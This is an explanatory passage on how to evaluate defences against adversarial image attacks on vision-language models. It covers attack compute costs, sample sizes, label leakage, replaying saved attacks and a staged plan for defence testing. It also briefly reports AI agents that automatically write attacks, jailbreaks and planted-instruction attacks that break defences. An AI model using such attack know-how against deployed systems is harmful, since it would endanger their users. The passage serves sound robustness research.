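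Researchers have to get a defence running before they can attack it. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested the defences from ICLR 2018, they spent five times as long re-implementing them as evaluating them. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 defence papers with public code. Most of the code still didn't run after a few hours of work, usually because of outdated libraries or missing instructions, which left only 46 papers.

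The attack itself then takes a lot of computing. Chen and colleagues describe a typical protocol in their paper on SmoothShift. They attacked 500 images per dataset in up to five rounds, each using a different reference answer, with 100 gradient steps per round. For each image they kept the lowest score from any round. When they attacked SmoothShift directly, they averaged over as many as 20 random versions of it at every step. The table compares the maximum cost with that of a small baseline:

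| Test | Images | Rounds | Steps per round | Random versions | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small baseline | 100 | 1 | 50 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Chen and colleagues, no defence in the attack | 500 | 5 | 100 | 1 | 250,000 |
| Chen and colleagues, averaging over the defence | 500 | 5 | 100 | 20 | 5,000,000 |

If each gradient takes a fifth of a second on one graphics card, the baseline takes about 17 minutes, the middle row 14 hours and the last row nearly 12 days. The real totals are lower because the attack stops early on some images, but each row covers only one model, one dataset and one budget.

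Defence-unaware tests take little compute partly because one set of adversarial images can be used against every test-time defence. Chen and colleagues compared twelve of these defences on LLaVA, using four datasets and two budgets. With shared images, that takes at most 8 × 250,000 = 2 million gradient steps. Attacking each defence separately would take 24 million steps without averaging, or 480 million if all twelve required averaging over 20 random versions. Chen and colleagues ran their most detailed defence-aware attack on only one dataset, and reused some earlier attack results for the 20-version setting.

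A team that lacks the resources to test a defence properly can report that. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined defences against text jailbreaks, every reported number comes from an attacker who knows the defence. Attacking one defence this way would have taken too many resources, and the paper identifies that defence instead of scoring it with a weaker test.

Random defences also need repeated runs during scoring, because an attacker can resubmit a picture until the model gets it wrong. If the model answers correctly on 90 percent of runs, an attacker who submits the picture 20 times has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one wrong answer. In *Auto-ART*, a review of robustness testing, Talluri (2026) recommends at least 50 runs.

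Finally, the evaluator must measure how the defence affects performance on ordinary pictures. Carlini and colleagues note that if attacks are rare and the resulting errors do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. If a defence rejects suspicious pictures, the evaluator must also report how many clean ones it rejects at each threshold. An attack-only baseline measures clean accuracy too, but only for the undefended model.

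### How many images a comparison needs

Suppose that one defence has a true robust accuracy of 40 percent and another 50 percent. A researcher tests each on its own random sample of n images and wants 80 percent power, meaning that the study would detect the difference four times out of five. With the usual 5 percent significance level, each sample needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.4\times 0.6+0.5\times 0.5\big]}{(0.5-0.4)^2}\approx 385$$

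images. With 100 images per group, the power is only about 30 percent, so the study would miss the difference more often than not. It could reliably detect a gap of 20 points, such as 40 against 60 percent, which takes about 94 images per group. A small sample can therefore separate a good defence from a very bad one, but not two that are fairly close.

Testing both defences on the same images usually lowers the requirement. Images that both defences handle correctly, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Only the others matter. Let b be the share of images that only the better defence gets right, and c the share that only the worse one gets right. The number of images needed is then roughly

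$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[b+c-(b-c)^2\big]}{(b-c)^2}$$

For the same comparison of 40 and 50 percent, this gives:

| How the results overlap | b | c | Images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The results are unrelated | 30% | 20% | about 385 |
| The defences tend to succeed on the same images | 15% | 5% | about 150 |
| The better one succeeds wherever the other does | 10% | 0% | about 70 |

The saving depends on the overlap, which nobody knows before running the study. Two versions of adversarial training may well fail on much the same images. A purifier and a hardened encoder may share fewer failures, and if they tended to succeed on different images, the study would need more than 385 images.

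Real differences between defences are often much smaller than ten points. In Schlarmann and colleagues' test on VQAv2, with training and attack both at 4/255, TeCoA scored 31.7 percent and FARE 30.5. If each answer is scored as right or wrong and each defence is tested on a separate sample, detecting a true difference of that size would take more than 23,000 images per defence. Ranking five defences means comparing ten pairs, and each comparison could show a false difference by chance. A standard correction divides the significance level by ten, which raises the number of images needed to detect a ten-point gap from 385 per defence to about 650.

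The harm to clean images is also usually small, so measuring it takes a large sample too. Suppose a cleaning step makes a model's correct answers wrong on 5 percent of clean images and its wrong answers correct on another 2 percent. Detecting that net loss of three points takes about 600 images. Large samples of clean images are easier to test because they need no attack. Chen and colleagues used the full evaluation sets for their clean scores but only 500 images per dataset for their attacks.

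### Label leakage

Some choices, such as whether to attack images that the model already gets wrong, barely affect a baseline but can ruin a defence test.

In a baseline, these images start out wrong and almost always stay wrong, so attacking them hardly affects accuracy under attack. The choice to attack them is harmless as long as the researcher states whether they count towards the attack success rate. But in a test of a defence that corrects features, attacking them can give the defence credit for images that were already wrong before the attack. Malik and colleagues call this label leakage.

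Suppose CLIP misclassifies a picture of a cat as a dog. An untargeted PGD attack uses the true label, so it still moves the picture's features away from "cat". A defence such as AOM pushes the features back the other way, which can carry them past their starting point and into the region that CLIP labels "cat". The score then counts this as a successful defence, even though CLIP misclassified the original picture. The defence reached the correct class by reversing a direction that the attack had computed from the true label.

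The effect on the score is easy to write down. Let a be the undefended model's clean accuracy, h the share of its originally correct images that are still correct after the attack and the defence, and ℓ the share of its originally wrong images that become correct. Then

$$\text{reported accuracy}=a\,h+(1-a)\,\ell$$

With no defence, ℓ is close to zero. With a strong correction it can be large.

Malik and colleagues measured this on the 12 datasets they used to test ReACT-CLIP, which contain 142,606 test images. CLIP's average clean accuracy on them is 66.5 percent, so it gets about a third of the images wrong. They attacked every image and then applied the correction that AOM and Defend-CLIP use, varying its strength and the amount of noise. At the worst setting, roughly two-thirds of the images that CLIP had got wrong were then classified correctly.

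With a strong correction, reported accuracy reached 73.5 percent at 1/255, 81.9 at 4/255, 80.6 at 8/255 and 85.3 at 16/255. All four exceed CLIP's clean accuracy, and the highest came from the largest attack budget. If two-thirds of the wrong images leaked at that budget, those leaks would account for about 22 of the 85.3 points.

As a control, Malik and colleagues applied the correction to the same originally wrong images without attacking them first, and almost none became correct. The correction can therefore fix CLIP's mistakes only after an attack has supplied the direction. When the team counted as successes only images that CLIP had originally got right, no setting exceeded 66.5 percent.

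Leakage also affects defences at their published settings. It raised Defend-CLIP's reported accuracy by 3.7 points at a budget of 1/255, 4.5 at 4/255, and 2.3 and 0.5 at the two larger budgets. Without leakage, AOM led Defend-CLIP by 2.8 points at 4/255, so an error of 4.5 points in one score could reverse their ranking. The inflation was largest on datasets where CLIP does poorly, because those contain more misclassified images to leak.

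Testing a defence only on attacked images can also distort its design. When Malik and colleagues attacked every image, reported accuracy kept rising as they strengthened the correction, and passed CLIP's accuracy on clean images at a strength of about 1.4 or 1.5. A designer who tuned the defence on that score would always choose the strongest correction available.

Attacking only the images the model classifies correctly fixes the scoring, but the correction can still reverse PGD's perturbations to those images. Removing that advantage requires an attack designed to account for the correction.

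### A cheap test can still rule a defence out

A fixed attack can still show that a defence fails, since an informed attacker can use the same images.

For example, Chen and colleagues report results for ET3, a 2026 test-time defence that adjusts a picture to lower an "energy" score computed from the model's outputs. On Qwen3.5-4B, with attacks at 4/255, text-reading accuracy was 4.36 percent without a defence and 4.56 percent with ET3. ET3 gave almost no protection in that setting, and this was clear without a defence-aware attack.

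To refute a defence, though, a researcher has to attack it within the threat model its designers stated, according to Carlini and colleagues. Zini and colleagues' smallest budget was nearly 13/255. If their attack defeated a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, the result would be useful, but it wouldn't contradict a claim of robustness at 4/255. The researcher also has to run the defence correctly. A mistake in its code or settings can make a sound defence look useless, and researchers doing small studies rarely have time to track such mistakes down.

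The defences that survive are a bigger problem. If a baseline includes a table of the model's accuracy on attacked images after each of five cleaning methods, readers will take the top method as the best, though it may only be the one that happens to disrupt this particular attack. Researchers using a quick test should decide beforehand that it has two possible results, "fails" and "not shown to fail", and should not rank the defences.

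### Readers want to know what to do

Someone who reads that an attack fools a model on 90 percent of images will reasonably ask how to prevent it. If the study leaves out defences, that reader may think nothing helps.

But a baseline can answer the question without testing a defence. It can refer readers to evaluations in which the attackers knew the defence, and report the attack budget, the accuracy under attack and the loss of clean accuracy. Schlarmann and colleagues' direct attack on LLaVA with a FARE encoder gives a developer a much better idea of what to expect than a quick test of JPEG compression would. A quick test can even do harm if the developer adds compression and then drops other precautions. Some precautions don't depend on robustness figures, such as requiring a person's approval before a system takes any consequential action in response to a stranger's picture.

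### Hardened models that anyone can download

Public models that have already been adversarially trained are an exception to this argument. Their defence is in the weights, so the attack used on the baseline is enough to test them, and each extra model takes about as much work as the first. A small study can reasonably include one.

The result is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports direct attacks on hardened image classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and a budget of 4/255. For eleven of these classifiers, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points higher under 100-step PGD than under AutoAttack, so PGD overstated the robustness of all eleven.

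A weak attack can change how defences rank. Under PGD, one classifier led another by 48.4 to 46.0 percent, but under AutoAttack it trailed by 42.4 to 43.1. That 0.7-point gap is only seven images, too few to show that the second classifier is better, but the first one's lead had disappeared. Testing more images with PGD would not have revealed this, because a larger sample reduces random error but does not make the attack stronger.

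Carlini and colleagues also warn against testing a model only with the attack used to train it, since the model may have adapted specifically to that attack. Most hardened CLIP encoders were trained on PGD, which is also the usual baseline attack.

The exception no longer applies once someone adds a test-time step. Chen and colleagues put SmoothShift in front of TeCoA and FARE encoders and report higher accuracy than with any competing method on all eight datasets they tried. However, their attack didn't account for SmoothShift, so the combined system would need a new attack designed for it.

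### Agents that write the attacks

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that defence-aware attacks "cannot be automated" and always need careful tuning to the defence. AI agents have since begun to automate them, which could make testing a defence fairly much less laborious.

*AutoAdvExBench* measures this directly by giving an agent a paper describing a defence, along with its code, and asking it to produce images that defeat the defence. In the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their best combination of agents broke 87 percent of defences in simplified code written for teaching, but 37 percent of those in real research code. On the real code, Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13 percent and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 30 percent. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so these figures probably understate what today's agents can do.

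Later results on language models suggest the same. In *Claudini* (2026), agents developed attacks that beat more than 30 existing methods at jailbreaks and at planting hidden instructions. The agents invented no fundamentally new kind of algorithm, and even simple tuning improved existing attacks substantially. Improving known attacks may be enough to break many defences, since Tramèr and colleagues also needed only known techniques to break all thirteen they tested. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes coding assistants that read the code of three defences against planted instructions and wrote attacks tailored to them. Attack success rates rose by up to 50 to 60 percent. Both papers concern attacks on text, so they don't show how well agents would do against defences for images.

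Attacks are cheaper when an agent writes the code instead of a researcher, which partly weakens the premise about cost. But someone still has to pay for up to 5 million gradient computations per model, dataset and budget, and comparing two defences takes as many images as before.

An agent's failure to break a defence is also hard to interpret unless the agent usually breaks defences that don't work. In the earlier example, where one defence in five worked, if the agent broke 37 percent of the failing defences, a defence that survived would have a 27 percent chance of working, compared with 23 percent after the fixed attack. If the agent broke 95 percent of them, the chance would be 83 percent. A small team with access to such an agent could learn a good deal about a defence if it first tested the agent on similar defences known to be broken.

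## How a later defence study can build on the baseline

Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing defences, only one re-tested earlier defences. An attack-only baseline can make re-testing easier if its records are good enough for another team to use.

In an invented example, a small team attacks LLaVA-1.5-7B on 200 pictures from VQAv2, with one question per picture, using 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 4/255. It also runs the usual controls, clean pictures and random noise. The model answers 150 questions correctly before the attack and only 5 of those afterwards. A year later, another team wants to know whether DiffPure or the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 would protect this model.

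### What the baseline should save

The second team needs these records:

- The identifier of every picture, with its question and reference answers. The team has to find the same clean pictures again, and to avoid them when it draws a fresh sample.
- Which questions the model answered correctly before the attack. Only those 150 answers can show what a defence preserves, because the model has no correct answer to lose on the other 50 pictures.
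- The model's full answer to each clean, noisy and attacked picture. A total of 5 out of 150 doesn't show which pictures survived, so it can't support a picture-by-picture comparison of two defences.
- The attacked pictures themselves, including those that failed to fool the model. Replaying clean pictures in their place would make a defence look strong.
- The attack settings: loss, budget, number and size of steps, restarts and numerical precision. The team will run the same attack on the hardened encoder.
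- The random seeds for the sample, the noise and the attack's starting points. With them, the team can tell a coding error from chance variation.
- The exact versions of the model's weights, the prompt and the software that prepares pictures for the model.

The full answers matter because attacks can succeed in more than one way. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) made ten small square patches, each designed to make a classifier report a chosen object, and pasted each onto 5,000 photographs. The patches almost never made adversarially trained classifiers report the chosen object, but they lowered those classifiers' accuracy about as much as that of ordinary ones. Recording only how often the chosen object was reported would have made the adversarially trained classifiers look almost immune.

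Saving 200 pictures at 224 by 224 pixels takes only about 30 megabytes uncompressed. The file format must be lossless, because JPEG compression is itself a defence. Even a lossless file usually rounds each colour value to a whole level, which can shift it by half a level when the whole attack budget is four levels. The baseline team should therefore score the saved files rather than the unrounded pictures in memory.

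Software versions are easy to overlook. Many researchers load open models through a Hugging Face library that also resizes and rescales the pictures. Hugging Face's *Image Processor* documentation describes interchangeable versions of this step, one of which is the default. A user's forum question, *What means “using a slow image processor?*, quotes the library's warning that a change of default would cause "minor differences in outputs". A reply in another thread, *What is ViTImageProcessor doing?*, explains that resizing methods don't match exactly across software frameworks.

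Small differences in setup may affect results more for attacked pictures than for ordinary ones. In Chen and colleagues' tests of SmoothShift, small geometric changes alone undid most of an attack's damage, and a different resizing method could have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues also report 48.61 percent accuracy on TextVQA for undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B, while Schlarmann and colleagues report 37.1 percent. Neither group explains the gap, which could come from the prompt, the picture size or the scoring.

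Croce and colleagues re-tested a defence that corrects a network's internal activations. The trained weights weren't public and some settings were undocumented, so the researchers trained their own network and searched for settings that roughly matched the published results. The original paper had reported about 50 percent accuracy under attack at 2/255, while the reconstruction scored 34.5 percent in a similar test. Nobody can say how much of the difference came from the reconstruction.

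### Three stages and their rules

Before testing any defence, the second team runs the undefended model on the saved pictures. The model should again get about 5 of the 150 answers right. If it gets 60 right, something in the new setup is weakening the attack, and any defence tested there would look more effective than it is.

The team also sets its requirements in advance. In this example, a defence must preserve at least half of the answers that were right before the attack, and must not lower the score on any clean task by more than ten points.

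| Stage | The team rejects the defence if | What it may claim if it stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the saved pictures | It clearly keeps fewer than half of the 150 correct answers | The defence failed, or was not shown to fail, on pictures made without it in mind |
| Test clean pictures | Any task loses more than ten points | The replay result, and the cost on the tasks tested |
| Attack the finished defence on fresh pictures | It clearly keeps fewer than half of the correct answers | Accuracy under the strongest attack tried, for this model and budget |

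"Clearly" means that the whole 95 percent Wilson interval lies below 50 percent. With 150 pictures, that happens when 62 or fewer answers survive.

### Replaying the saved pictures

The team runs the 150 attacked pictures through each defence, along with their clean and noisy versions. The clean versions show whether a wrong answer comes from the attack or from the defence. They also make the comparison fair, because the clean and attacked scores come from the same pictures. In tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, LLaVA with the FARE encoder scored higher on replayed COCO pictures (105.3) than on clean ones (102.4), probably because they used 500 pictures for the replay and every available picture for the clean score.

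Replaying saved attacks is an established shortcut. Pintor and colleagues tested 127 classifiers with their patches, and they describe the result as approximate and a quick first step in evaluating a new defence.

A replay can even make a defence look helpful when it actually reduces robustness. In Croce and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained classifier had 49.3 percent robust accuracy. With AID-purifier added, that rose to 56.0 percent on replayed pictures but fell to 43.8 percent under direct attack. The activation-correcting defence did even worse, with 34.5 percent on replayed pictures and 5.6 percent under direct attack.

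FARE and DiffPure would probably both pass this stage. The team could publish at that point if it described the attack accurately. Malik and colleagues do this in the "Attack Scope" appendix of their paper on detecting attacks with strong noise. They name the attack, state that they ran it on CLIP without any defence, and list the defences they then applied to the resulting pictures. Readers therefore know what the scores measure, even if they dispute whether that attacker is realistic.

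### Measuring the cost on clean pictures

This stage needs no attack, so the team can use full evaluation sets. The tasks should include some that depend on fine detail. Chen and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5-4B show why, with clean accuracy in percent:

| Cleaning step | VQAv2 (general questions) | TextVQA (reading text) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.44 | 71.10 |
| Frequency compression | 78.30 | 54.91 |
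| F3-v3, a purifier made for vision-language models | 66.08 | 36.94 |

A team that tested only general questions would approve frequency compression, which lowers scores by about 2 points on general questions but 16 on reading text. F3-v3 would fail on both kinds of task.

The FARE encoder would pass narrowly. In LLaVA, it lowered accuracy from 74.5 to 68.3 percent on VQAv2 and from 37.1 to 27.6 percent on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images. The TextVQA loss of 9.5 points is about a quarter of the original accuracy, so a developer whose product reads receipts should set a stricter limit. LLaVA's score also fell from 84.5 to 76.3 on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture. Accuracy on science questions with pictures fell less, from 64.5 to 62.3 percent.

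DiffPure's result is harder to predict. In the CoDefend tests, DiffPure considerably changed LLaVA's captions of clean pictures, so it might fail on reading text. If it does, the team can drop DiffPure and skip the part of the study that needs the most compute.

### Attacking the finished defence

The team now fixes every setting of each defence that remains. The name "DiffPure" doesn't fully describe a defence without its settings, which include the amount of noise, the number of denoising steps and the sampler (the procedure that carries out those steps). Li and colleagues found that using fewer steps significantly lowered both clean accuracy and robustness with one common sampler, but barely changed robustness with another that adds no randomness while denoising.

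The team designs its attacks only after it has settled the defences, because changing a defence later would make the attacks out of date. It can develop the attacks on the 200 saved pictures, but it needs new pictures for the final test, since by then both the defences and the attacks may fit the old ones unusually well. About 400 new pictures would be enough to detect a ten-point difference between two defences. The undefended model should answer about 300 of them correctly, and the team attacks only those.

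A team testing the FARE encoder can reuse most of the baseline's code. The team computes gradients through the new weights and, because the encoder was trained against PGD, adds a second attack with a different loss. It then scores each picture by whichever attack does more damage.

Attacking DiffPure requires exact gradients through the purifier and LLaVA together, averaged over many random runs at every step. Li and colleagues say such a test takes a lot of computation on small-image classifiers but is worthwhile, and LLaVA would require even more. A team without enough computing power should stop testing DiffPure after the clean pictures and say so, even if it finishes testing the encoder. It shouldn't then rank the two defences, because their results would come from different stages of testing.

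Carlini and colleagues recommend checking an attack on a random defence by fixing the random numbers. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that DiffPure's robustness fell only from 88 to 67 percent when its added noise was the same every time. The paper concludes that most of the protection comes from the denoising, but the attack may simply have been weak. When Liu and colleagues gave a stronger attack the random numbers used by a similar purifier, accuracy fell to 16.80 percent. The test conditions may differ, but a figure as high as 67 percent is a reason to examine the attack before crediting the defence.

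For the final score, the team runs DiffPure at least 50 times on each attacked picture. The team reports the average accuracy, which applies if the attacker has one try, and the share of pictures answered correctly in every run, which applies if the attacker can keep resubmitting. The requirement has to specify which of these two scores it refers to. The FARE encoder uses no random numbers, so one run is enough if LLaVA's answers aren't random either.

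Schlarmann and colleagues' direct attack suggests how the encoder would do. At 4/255, LLaVA with this encoder answered 30.5 percent of VQAv2 questions correctly, compared with 74.5 percent for the original model on clean pictures. That amounts to keeping roughly 41 percent of the correct answers. If 123 of 300 answers stayed correct, the Wilson interval would run from about 36 to 47 percent, so the encoder would miss the requirement after passing both earlier stages. It would still be far better than no defence, and the team should report that too.

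If the whole interval lay above 50 percent, the team could say that the defence met the requirement against the strongest attack it tried. If the interval included 50 percent, the team could not tell whether the defence met the requirement.

### What the baseline paper should say about defences

The first team can state the scope of its work in three sentences:

We measured how often PGD, at a budget of 4/255, changed correct answers from undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B to wrong ones on 200 picture-question pairs. We tested no defences, so our results do not show how a defended version would perform. We have released the attacked pictures, per-picture answers and settings for later defence studies to use.

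The team attacked only the undefended model, so it has no evidence that the model cannot be defended. The results for LLaVA with the FARE encoder contradict that conclusion.

The other is "JPEG compression solves the problem", which a team might write after compressing its saved pictures and seeing the right answers return. *DRIFT* (2026) tested this on a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera pictures. The attack pastes a small patch into the picture. Without compression, it made the robot fail at nearly every task it could otherwise do. At JPEG quality 50 on a scale of 1 to 100, a patch made without compression in mind succeeded 2 percent of the time, while one made with compression in mind succeeded 28.7 percent of the time. The paper therefore describes JPEG as a simple mitigation, not a general defence.

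The compression quality also matters. At quality 75 or higher, the original patch still succeeded 75 to 100 percent of the time on two of the four task groups. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a 94.2 percent success rate against Qwen2.5-VL's captions after compression at quality 90.

A different kind of attack may also get through compression. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) used altered pictures to make MiniGPT-4 answer questions in a positive tone. This worked 44 percent of the time without compression and 23 percent with it, close to the 18 percent for clean pictures. With a visible patch, the rate fell only from 54 to 52 percent. The patch exceeds a 4/255 budget, so this result wouldn't refute a claim limited to small perturbations, but the claim that compression "solves the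 problem" has no such limit. If the team reports its JPEG test, it should give the quality setting and the budget, and say that the attack did not account for compression.
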